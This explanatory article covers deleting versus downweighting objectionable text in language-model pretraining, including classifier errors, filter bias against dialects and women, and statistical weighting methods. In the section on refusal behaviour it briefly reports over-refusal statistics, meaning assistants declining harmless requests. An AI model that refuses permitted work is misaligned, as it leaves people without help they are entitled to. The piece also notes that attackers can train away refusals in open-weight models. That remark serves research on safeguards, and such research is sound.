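# Downweighting or removing objectionable text in language-model pretraining data

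## The choice: delete flagged text or let it count for less

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model and often takes the most computation and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer gathers a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and trains a neural network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens. Later stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them.

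A large pretraining corpus contains insults, threats, spam and instructions for making weapons. Developers flag such material with classifiers or simple rules, which can flag the wrong text. Developers can then delete the flagged text, or keep it and let it count for less in training.

A company that moderates web forums needs a model that can identify hateful posts, while a company that runs a chatbot needs one that will not write them. Both may well build on the same pretrained model, whose developer has already decided how to treat such posts in the training data.

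### One loss and one weight

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, so as to reduce a number called the loss. For a single document i, made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss adds up how badly the model predicted each token from those before it:

ℓᵢ(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A term is near zero when the model gave the actual next token a high probability, and large when it gave a low one. The loss for the corpus is the sum over documents, and a weight can enter that sum:

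L(θ) = Σᵢ w(sᵢ) ℓᵢ(θ)

Here sᵢ is the score that a classifier gives document i, and the function w turns that score into a weight. The score can have more than two levels: *Safety Pretraining* (2025) grades text on five levels of safety risk. If w = 1 for every document, all documents count fully. If w = 0 for flagged documents, they contribute nothing to the sum, which is hard removal. Weights between 0 and 1 give soft downweighting. With w = 0.25, for example, the developer can show the model the forum post a quarter as often, or show it every time and multiply its loss by a quarter. On average, the post contributes the same amount to the gradient either way. Weights can also apply to single tokens, so that a document loses only its worst passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) applies hard removal to individual tokens.

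The weighted loss has a target that one can write down. Let p(x) be the share of document x in the corpus. A model with unlimited capacity and data would minimise the loss by giving x the probability

q(x) = w(x) p(x) / Σᵧ w(y) p(y)

A weight of 0.1 on hateful posts therefore makes this ideal model roughly ten times less likely to write one unprompted. But if a user types the first half of a hateful post, and every document in the corpus with that opening has the same weight of 0.1, the ideal model continues the post exactly as it would have without downweighting, because the weight cancels from the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability. If those documents are deleted instead, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the continuation depends on how the model generalises from other text. Real models train on finite text and fall short of the ideal, so a lower weight probably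 also makes them worse at continuing the post, though experiments would be needed to show how much worse.

In a corpus as large as Beam's, even a small share of hateful text amounts to many tokens. If one percent were hateful, that would be 238 billion tokens, and giving them all a weight of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of 23.8 billion. A filter that deleted nine tenths of the hateful text would also leave 23.8 billion tokens, which it had failed to detect and which would count at full weight. Deleting flagged text therefore doesn't eliminate exposure to harmful text.

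Four related treatments cannot be expressed as a weight between zero and one. Loss masking keeps the post in the model's context but leaves its tokens out of the loss, so the model is not trained to predict them. A warning tag in front of the post lets the model learn it as part of a marked category, which the developer can later steer the model away from. Rewriting replaces the post with a different text on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the post is hateful. A penalty for predicting the post raises the loss as the model gives the post's tokens more probability, roughly like a negative weight.

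### Four outcomes

Recognition is the ability to tell harmful text from harmless text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured it by training each pretrained model a little further (fine-tuning) on labelled examples of hate speech and social bias, then testing it on new examples. Every model was fine-tuned the same way, so systematic differences in the results had to come from pretraining.

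Harmful generation is the rate at which the model itself produces toxic or dangerous text. Longpre and colleagues gave their models prompts likely to draw out toxic or biased text, and measured the share of continuations that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. A model can be good at recognizing toxic text and still generate a lot of it. The forum moderator cares about recognition, while the chatbot company cares about both recognition and generation, because a chatbot also has to notice when a user is being hateful.

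A model's knowledge of dangerous subjects is separate from its tone, so a model that writes politely may still be able to explain how to culture a pathogen. Researchers usually test such knowledge without requesting instructions, by using proxy questions about the surrounding science.

Refusal behaviour is how the finished assistant responds to requests. Describing it takes two numbers, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model can do well on one measure and less well on the other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests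 somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Post-training shapes refusal directly, so the effect of pretraining data is harder to isolate for refusal than for recognition.

### The case for keeping and the case for deleting

The argument for keeping flagged text is that a model cannot recognise what it was never trained on. Hateful posts rely on slang, coded insults and allusions that change from forum to forum. Fine-tuning a moderation model on a few thousand labelled posts relies on pretraining having already covered this language. If the developer deleted it all, fine-tuning has to teach both the vocabulary and the distinction between its hateful and harmless uses. The same reasoning applies to refusal, since a chatbot that does not recognise a request as harmful has no basis for declining it.

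The claim is too strong if taken literally. News reports, court judgments and replies that condemn a hateful post all describe hatred without being hateful themselves, and a model can learn from them if the filter leaves them in. A developer can also supply labelled examples after pretraining. A weaker claim remains, that less exposure makes recognition worse or harder to restore.

The argument for deletion is that a model cannot reproduce what it has never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering text about biological threats, hypothesises that an attacker will find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that did not pick up unsafe knowledge in pretraining. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, because an attacker can train away a habit of refusing but cannot uncover knowledge the model never had. *Position*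 (2026), a paper on how alignment methods might serve censors, likewise says that a model cannot generate information absent from its pretraining unless someone teaches it afterwards or supplies it in the context. The second exception matters more for a model that can search the web, because a search puts the missing page into the context.

This argument applies better to some kinds of text than others. A laboratory protocol contains particular facts that a model is unlikely to infer, so deletion can plausibly keep them out. The hateful forum post contains little information and mostly ordinary words, so a model that has learned what contempt is and what groups of people exist can produce something similar without it.

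Both arguments can hold because they concern different outcomes. A fractional weight helps only if exposure to flagged text affects those outcomes differently. If a model learns to recognise hateful posts from relatively few examples, while its tendency to write them keeps growing with their share of the corpus, then a weight of 0.1 preserves most of the recognition and removes much of the imitation. If both grow at the same pace, a fractional weight reduces recognition as much as it reduces imitation. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic documents produced less toxic text but generalised less well. However, they varied the amount of flagged text by deleting every document above a toxicity cutoff and changing the cutoff, so they did not test fractional weights.

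Both mistakes also occur with text far milder than hate speech. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, had annotators judge individual sentences. They marked 35 as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis gummies that the filters did not flag. A model trained on such sentences may repeat the brand names when a user asks about drugs. The annotators marked 76 others as practical how-to information worth keeping, and one objected that deleting such a sentence would deprive people with a medical condition of information about it. These are people's judgements of likely harm, collected without training a model.

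### From the C4 blocklist to Llama 2

An early and influential approach was to delete documents using a word list. Researchers at Google built C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of English web pages from 2019, for their T5 model. According to Longpre and colleagues, they removed every document that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A single listed word therefore reduces a document's weight from 1 to 0, even if the page quotes a slur in order to condemn it. Hateful posts that avoid the listed words keep their full weight.

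Deletion affects some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to web pages from August 2024 and counted the named people in the deleted sentences. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people they class as post-colonial by origin, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

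Meta, by contrast, chose not to scrub toxic text from the pretraining data for its open-weight model Llama 2. In *Llama 2* (2023), the company explained that a base model trained on unfiltered text may adapt better to more tasks, including hate speech detection, and that light filtering is less likely to remove some demographic groups from the data by accident. Meta also observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data had needed fewer examples in later safety training. Llama 2 did not beat other models on measures of toxicity, which Meta thought might be a result of the light filtering, and the company warned that anyone deploying the base model should add further safeguards.

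The Llama 2 decision is often cited first in favour of keeping toxic text, but it deserves some caution as evidence. The toxicity comparison was with models that differed from Llama 2 in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of filtering, and Meta offered its explanation as speculation. Meta also kept the toxic text without downweighting it for toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that for Llama 3 Meta again detected toxic content without removing it, and used the information at a later step.

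### What developers do now

Pretraining filters are now standard in accounts of AI safety. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI companies, lists data filtering among the ways to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge or abilities at all. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), from the research institute GovAI, includes it among five current safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. The emphasis has moved from offensive language, which the C4 list targeted, towards dangerous knowledge.

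OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge of biology, out of the pretraining data for the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to the model card quoted by Fortune (2025). That same year, Anthropic described on its Alignment Science blog an experiment in filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. It has published less detail about data filtering for its 2026 models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which could describe filtering for quality as well as for harm. Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal data out of Beam's corpus, and in November 2026 it still planned to filter for specific harms.

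The most informative recent figures come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported for Reuters that the company announced in October 2026 that it had removed cybersecurity data but kept general coding material in developing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. The drop is modest, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. The result is also not strictly about pretraining. Kimi's launch post describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, places the removal in mid-training, which follows the main pretraining run, and in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks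 for reward. The new model could therefore have kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about security from its original corpus.

These developers describe deletion, but seldom in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any strategy for filtering harmful text. They also found that disclosure had declined since the first wave of documented filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that the large companies have the means to run such experiments but keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. Academic and nonprofit groups are freer to publish, but most cannot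 afford the training runs.

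## Scoring the text, and what the score gets wrong

The weight function w(s) depends on a score s for each document, sentence or (in Rathi and Radford's work) token. Developers get scores from word lists, from classifiers trained on human ratings or a larger model's labels, and from a language model's predictions. Each source produces different errors, and a wrong score leads to a wrong weight whether the developer deletes flagged text or only downweights it.

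### Where scores come from

The choice of words in a word list determines what counts as harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over the same web pages. The most frequent matches for C4's list were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of slurs, included "slave", "blacks" and the phrase "married to", so it could flag a sentence about a wedding as hate speech.

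Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have rated and can take some account of context, but different classifiers flag different text. The tool profanity-check, which helped to filter the Pile corpus, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by the classifier used for the Dolma corpus. Perspective API, which outputs a probability of toxicity, flagged far fewer sentences than either. Many researchers have relied on Perspective, but it will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Developers who tuned a filter to its scores will need another classifier and a new cutoff.

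A large language model can follow a more detailed definition of harm, but running it over a whole corpus is expensive. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o, used it to label three million web pages, and trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of them. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and reproduces GPT-4o's judgements, including some of its errors. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that only report hateful statements or violence, a kind of page that GPT-4o also had trouble classifying.

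An earlier method used no harm labels at all. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered text and wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the racist or nationalist rhetoric that they wanted to remove. They appended each phrase t to the opening of each document d, and had the model calculate how likely the phrase was as a continuation:

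s(d) = maxₜ log p(t | d)

If a white supremacist slogan follows naturally from a document, the document probably expresses similar views. The researchers deleted every document with a score above −4.0, which shrank the corpus by 3.7%. Models trained on the rest produced less toxic text, but did slightly worse on two language-modelling benchmarks than models trained on unfiltered text. Perspective missed most of what this method removed. It defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so it can miss politely worded propaganda.

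However, most of the documents flagged for removal were harmless, partly because harmful documents are rare. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues read a sample of documents and judged 9.43% of the flagged ones harmful and 83.16% harmless. Another 5.86% described harmful views neutrally or argued against them. The score was still informative, since only 0.66% of the documents not flagged were harmful.

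### Thresholds and the base rate

To delete text, a developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. On 491 web pages labelled by two experts, Mendu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 for Perspective, compared with 0.87 and 0.79 for their GPT-4o prompt. They split each page into 500-character pieces and flagged the page if any piece scored above 0.4, so longer pages had more chances to be flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8 on single sentences, so "filtered with Perspective" can refer to very different filters.

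Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful documents in the corpus. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 harmful documents and 29,400 of the 980,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 38%, because 18,000 of the 47,400 flagged documents are harmful. If 20% of the corpus were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 88%. At 0.1%, which might be more realistic for a narrow subject such as culturing pathogens, its precision would be 3%.

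Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. Mendu and colleagues also tested Perspective on sentences that OpenAI had released for evaluating moderation tools, and reported a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.55. But 31% of those sentences are toxic. Perspective therefore wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the harmless ones, and at that rate its precision on a corpus with 2% harmful text would be about 17%. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to recognize as harmless than sentences from a moderation test, so the true precision may be higher. HarmFormer's precision of 0.88 should also be adjusted downward, because its creators left many safe pages out of its training and test data.

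In the worked example, deleting all flagged text leaves the 2,000 harmful documents that the classifier missed. Giving flagged text a weight of 0.2 leaves those 2,000 at full weight plus a fifth of the 18,000 that the classifier caught, the equivalent of 5,600 harmful documents. It also keeps the equivalent of 5,880 harmless documents that deletion would remove. Harmful text falls from 2% of the corpus to 0.2% with deletion and to 0.6% with downweighting, while the loss of harmless text is 3% with deletion and 2.4% with downweighting. On these totals, downweighting leaves nearly three times as much harmful text as deletion and keeps an extra 0.6% of the harmless text. The case for it is stronger if the wrongly flagged documents are unusually valuable or hard to replace.

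### Harmful topics and toxic intent

A crude filter flags a page on suicide prevention as well as a page that encourages suicide, because the two share much of their vocabulary. To separate such pages, Mendu and colleagues use three classes. "Toxic" pages promote harm or give instructions for it, "topical" pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. Under this scheme, an ethical-hacking tutorial is topical and a guide to financial fraud is toxic. The classes cover hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

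GPT-4o labeled 4.1% of pages in the raw web sample as toxic and 3.4% as topical. In C4, where a word-list filter had already removed many sexual pages, it labeled 2.1% as toxic and 6.8% as topical. A perfect detector of harmful topics would flag about three topical pages in C4 for every toxic one, so 24% of the flagged pages would be toxic. These shares are uncertain, because even a low rate of false alarms among the many safe pages would inflate them.

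Downweighting cannot correct for a score that measures topic when the developer cares about intent. If every page about ethnic hatred gets a weight of 0.2, the model sees less of the subject, but propaganda makes up the same share of what it sees on that subject. A score that recognises intent would let the developer delete the propaganda and keep history lessons and court reports at full weight. HarmFormer does this well for sexual content, matching GPT-4o's toxic labels with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88. For hate and violence, its precision was only 0.59 and its recall 0.44, so its scores are much less reliable for a developer who wants to remove propaganda but keep the text that teaches a model to recognise hatred.

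### Whose text the filters remove

Filters also wrongly flag text by or about some groups of people more often than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. Only 31% of the deleted documents they examined were in largely sexual clusters, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list deleted 42% of documents that a dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it assigned to white-aligned English.

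The 42% figure depends on a weak dialect classifier. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the dialect) to read C4 texts that the same classifier had labeled as that dialect. The readers found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Deas and colleagues still found bias in the same direction in newer filters. Of the 16 automated filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove texts classified as African American Language than texts classified as white mainstream English. They selected these texts with the same classifier, so the size of that gap is uncertain too.

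Toxicity labels help to explain the bias. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out that raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and that much real abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to treat the dialect and the groups' names as signs of toxicity. The researchers tested a related treatment, detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining, rather than corpus filtering. When they used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generated text, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

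Stranisci and Hardmeier avoided guessing at authors' dialects by counting the people whom web pages mention. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used software to find personal names. They then matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, that records gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 matched mentions. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They ran C4's list and six other filters on the samples and recorded the percentage of each group's mentions that each one removed:

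| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
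| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The clearest pattern is by gender. C4's list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check removed mentions of women about two to four times as often as mentions of men, while Perspective showed almost no difference. The pattern by origin is mixed, and C4's list removed mentions of Western people more often than mentions of post-colonial people of the same gender. Some of the gender gap comes from text that many developers want to delete, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The study covers only people prominent enough to appear in the database, and the researchers did not train a model to measure the effect of the removals.

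The last two rows are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source. They removed far more text and affected men more, but were poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of sentences overall but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. Developers therefore cannot assume that filtering for quality also removes toxic text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* extends this work to groups that a database of names misses. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates apply only to the flagged sentences, not to all sentences about either group. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. However, the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated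 systems disagreed, so the filters are probably more precise on ordinary web text.

These audits all examine filters that delete the documents they flag. Giving flagged documents a fractional weight instead would reduce the losses without making them equal. If a filter flags 42% of documents in a rarer dialect and 6.2% in a more common one, deletion leaves 58% of the first and 94% of the second. A weight of 0.2 leaves the equivalent of 66% and 95%. The practical benefit could be larger than the change in these percentages, because the model would still see some of every kind of document in the rarer dialect.

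### What a graded weight needs from a score

Hard removal needs only scores that rank the documents well. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a developer squares them all, the order of the documents stays the same, and squaring the threshold too deletes exactly the same ones. Graded weights, however, would change. Under the rule w = 1 − s, a document with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, but squaring lowers its score to 0.25 and raises its weight to 0.75. Unless the scores have a definite meaning, the choice between those weights is arbitrary.

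Calibration supplies the meaning. A score is calibrated if 70% of the documents that score 0.7 are harmful, and likewise at every other level. The developer can then estimate what any weight function will do before training a model:

harmful text left = Σᵢ w(sᵢ) sᵢ

harmless text lost = Σᵢ (1 − w(sᵢ)) (1 − sᵢ)

Few of the scores described above can be read as the probability that a text is objectionable. A word list gives only 0 or 1, Ngo and colleagues' score is the log-probability of a slogan, and *Safety Pretraining* rates safety on a scale of levels. Even a number that looks like a probability can be badly wrong. In a related task, Deas and colleagues' readers found features of African American Language in 44.7% of texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those at 0.9 or above. If a toxicity score behaved that way, the rule w =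 1 − s would give the lowest weights to documents that were less likely to be toxic than those with middling scores.

A classifier can also lose its calibration when it moves to a corpus with a different share of harmful text. Suppose half of its training documents were harmful and it gives a new document a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of the corpus is harmful, the prior odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. Developers can correct the scores more directly by having people label a random sample of documents from each band of scores in the actual corpus, then using the share labeled harmful as the new score for that band. With 200 documents from a band where 38% are harmful, the estimate is usually within about seven percentage points. Developers need to repeat the check for each dialect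 or subject they care about, because a score that is right on average can still be far too high for a particular dialect or subject.

Calibration makes graded weights meaningful, but it does not show that they are better than deletion. Suppose a harmless document at full weight does an amount of good B, a harmful one does damage H, and neither amount depends on how many similar documents the model sees. A document with probability p of being harmful then contributes, on average,

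w × [(1 − p)B − pH]

This is linear in w, so the best weight is 1 if p is below B/(B + H) and 0 if it is above. In the worked example p is 0.38, so deletion is better if a harmful document does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Under this linear model, a weight of 0.2 is never better than both extremes, but it can be if the first few documents of a kind matter more than later ones, as may be true of a rare dialect or of hateful posts.

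### When to check the flagged text again

A flagged group that is 38% harmful may contain documents that a closer look could tell apart. A fractional weight treats them all alike, whereas a second classifier can separate them. It has to read only the 47,400 flagged documents, under 5% of the corpus, so the developer can afford a much larger model. Suppose it also flags 90% of the harmful documents in the group but only 20% of the harmless ones:

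| Treatment of flagged text | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of it | 2,000 | 29,400 |
| Give all of it a weight of 0.2 | 5,600 | 23,520 |
| Delete what the second classifier also flags | 3,800 | 5,880 |

The second classifier does better than downweighting on both measures. It also does better than deletion, unless the extra 1,800 harmful documents do more damage than 23,520 harmless ones do good. That could be true of weapons instructions but is less likely for insults.

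These results depend on the second classifier making different mistakes from the first. If both learned from raters who mistook African American English for abuse, the second would clear many other pages but leave those in the dialect flagged. The developer should therefore measure the second classifier's errors on the flagged documents, and do so separately for the groups those errors are most likely to harm.

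Human reviewers can catch shared mistakes, but they cannot read everything. At one minute per document, 47,400 documents take 790 hours, and the same share of C4's 365 million documents would take about 288,000 hours. Review is practical for samples used to calibrate a score, and for narrow categories where a single document could matter, such as detailed protocols for dangerous pathogens.

People also disagree about how to label a text. Mendu and colleagues' two experts agreed fairly well after working with written guidelines, but Deas and colleagues' three readers hardly agreed on whether a text reinforced stereotypes. When careful readers disagree about a document, another classifier trained on their labels is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, and it becomes easier to justify giving the document a fractional weight.

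## Choosing the weights: what statistics says about trimming and stabilising

A developer who decides to give a disputed document a fractional weight still has to choose the fraction. Statisticians have long faced a similar choice with surveys and medical records that include too many of some kinds of people and too few of others. Weights can correct the imbalance, but a few people with large weights may then dominate the result. The statistical work concerns surveys, patient records and simulations, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The closest real case is the image generator DALL·E 2, whose developers removed some training images outright and reweighted the rest.

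### Weights define a target

Suppose a survey reaches one in ten of a town's retired people and one in a hundred of its students. Inverse-probability weights make the sample match the town by counting each retired respondent 10 times and each student 100 times. Medical researchers use these weights to compare treated and untreated patients, since doctors may treat sicker people more often. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment. Each treated person gets the weight 1/e(x), and each untreated person gets 1/(1 − e(x)).

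Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, placed these weights in a larger family. If f(x) is the distribution of characteristics in the data, the analyst picks a function h(x), and the comparison then applies to a target population proportional to f(x)h(x). The weights are h(x)/e(x) for treated people and h(x)/(1 − e(x)) for untreated people:

| Target population | h(x) | Weight if treated | Weight if untreated |
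|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the data | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) |
| People like those treated | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) |
| People with scores between α and 1 − α | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | 1/e inside, 0 outside | 1/(1 − e) inside, 0 outside |
| People who could plausibly have been in either group | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e |

The weighted loss for a corpus has the same form. Its ideal model gives document x a probability proportional to p(x)w(x), so w corresponds to h. Hard removal resembles the h in the third row, and soft downweighting uses a graded h. A developer who chooses a weight function therefore chooses which body of text the model should imitate. Li and colleagues stress that no choice of h is automatic, and that it may depend on statistical, scientific and policy reasons.

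### Extreme weights

Inverse-probability weights can become very large. Li and colleagues compared health spending by white and Asian adults in a 2009 American survey, weighting the groups to match on 29 characteristics. One Asian woman with a body mass index of 55.4 received 32% of the total weight of the 1,522 Asian respondents. Her characteristics were so rare among the Asian respondents that the propensity model gave her a probability close to 1 of being white. Weighting also increased the differences between the two groups on several characteristics.

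Stabilising the weights is the mildest remedy. It replaces the 1 in the numerator with the overall share of people who received the same treatment, as *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes. If 10% of patients get a drug and a treated patient had only a 2% chance of getting it, the raw weight is 50 and the stabilised weight is 0.10/0.02 = 5. For a single yes-or-no treatment this makes no difference to a comparison of two weighted averages, because everyone in a group has the same numerator and it cancels. It matters more when doctors decide on treatment afresh at every visit. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* gives the stabilised weight for that case as a product over visits k:

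sw = ∏ₖ Pr(Aₖ | earlier treatment) / Pr(Aₖ | earlier treatment, medical history)

Here Aₖ is the treatment the patient received at visit k. If each of eight treatments has probability 0.5 given the patient's medical history, the raw weight is 2⁸ = 256. If each also has probability 0.6 given earlier treatment alone, the stabilised weight is (0.6/0.5)⁸, or about 4.3.

For a corpus, the simplest equivalent is to divide every weight by the average weight. If 10% of documents are flagged and given a weight of 0.2, and the rest have a weight of 1, the average is 0.92, so unflagged documents end up with 1.09 and flagged ones with 0.22. The ideal model stays the same, because a common factor cancels from q(x). Only the overall size of the gradient changes, which a developer can also adjust through the learning rate.

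Truncation caps each weight w at a threshold τ, replacing it with min(w, τ). Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, studied it for importance sampling, in which a researcher draws samples from one distribution and weights them to represent another. He showed that when the weights average about one, τ = √n is a good general choice for n samples, so 10,000 samples would have a cap of 100. Without a cap, the variance of the estimate can be infinite. The cap limits the variance to at most τ/n times the average squared value of the quantity of interest, but it biases the estimate by lowering the largest weights.

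Trimming drops the observations altogether. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out when this makes an estimate more precise. Suppose half of the patients have a propensity score of 0.5 and half have a score of 0.01, and outcomes are equally noisy for everyone. The variance of the estimated effect for all patients is proportional to the average of 1/[e(1 − e)], which is 52.5. Dropping the second half lowers this figure to 8, even after accounting for the smaller sample. Only about 1% of the dropped patients were treated, so they added mostly noise.

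Trimming can greatly reduce variance when the groups have little in common. In a well-known dataset on job training, Crump and colleagues' method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000. They acknowledged that the estimate applies only to the 312 people who remain. For many datasets, they found that simply dropping everyone with a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9 worked nearly as well as the exact rule. A shorter version appeared as *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009).

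Li and colleagues proposed overlap weights, shown in the last row of the table above. Each person's weight is the probability of being in the opposite group, so it never exceeds one, and it falls smoothly towards zero for people who were almost certain to be where they are. In the example with two halves, overlap weights give a variance of 7.7, slightly better than trimming. In the survey, the largest weight in the Asian group fell from 32% of the total to 0.08%. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, no other choice of h gives a lower variance in large samples. Li and colleagues calculated the variance for several artificial pairs of groups, relative to an unweighted comparison:

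| Difference between the groups | Inverse-probability weights | Trimmed to 0.1–0.9 | Overlap weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages differ modestly | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Averages differ a lot | 11.81 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Averages differ modestly, one group 20 times larger | 2.48 | 3.31 | 1.06 |
| One group far more spread out | 50.02 | 4.55 | 3.16 |

Trimming made the results worse in the third case, because the unequal group sizes pushed many ordinary people's scores past the cutoff. The columns also show slightly different quantities, since each method has its own target population. Overlap weights do better partly because their target population is the one about which the data are most informative.

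### How far to trim or cap

An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Lowering the cap on the weights usually reduces the variance and increases the bias, so the total is smallest at an intermediate cap. In one of Ionides's examples, the target was a normal distribution and the n samples came from a normal distribution three quarters as wide. A cap of n^0.25 was too strict, and its bias eventually outweighed the lower variance as n grew. A cap of n^0.75 was too loose to reduce the variance enough.

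The best cap also depends on the quality of the model that produced the weights. In *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people in each of three scenarios. They estimated propensity scores in several ways and capped the weights (which they call trimming) at percentiles from the 99th down to the 50th. In the hardest scenario, a simple logistic regression missed important interactions, and the estimated treatment effect was off by 30.3%. A cap at the 87th percentile reduced the error to 6.5%, but stricter caps increased it again. Boosted regression trees, a more flexible method, did about as well uncapped as logistic regression did with the best cap, and capping did not improve them.

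Lee and colleagues concluded that analysts should improve the model that produces the weights before adjusting the weights. The same advice applies to a developer whose toxicity classifier mislabels a dialect as abuse.

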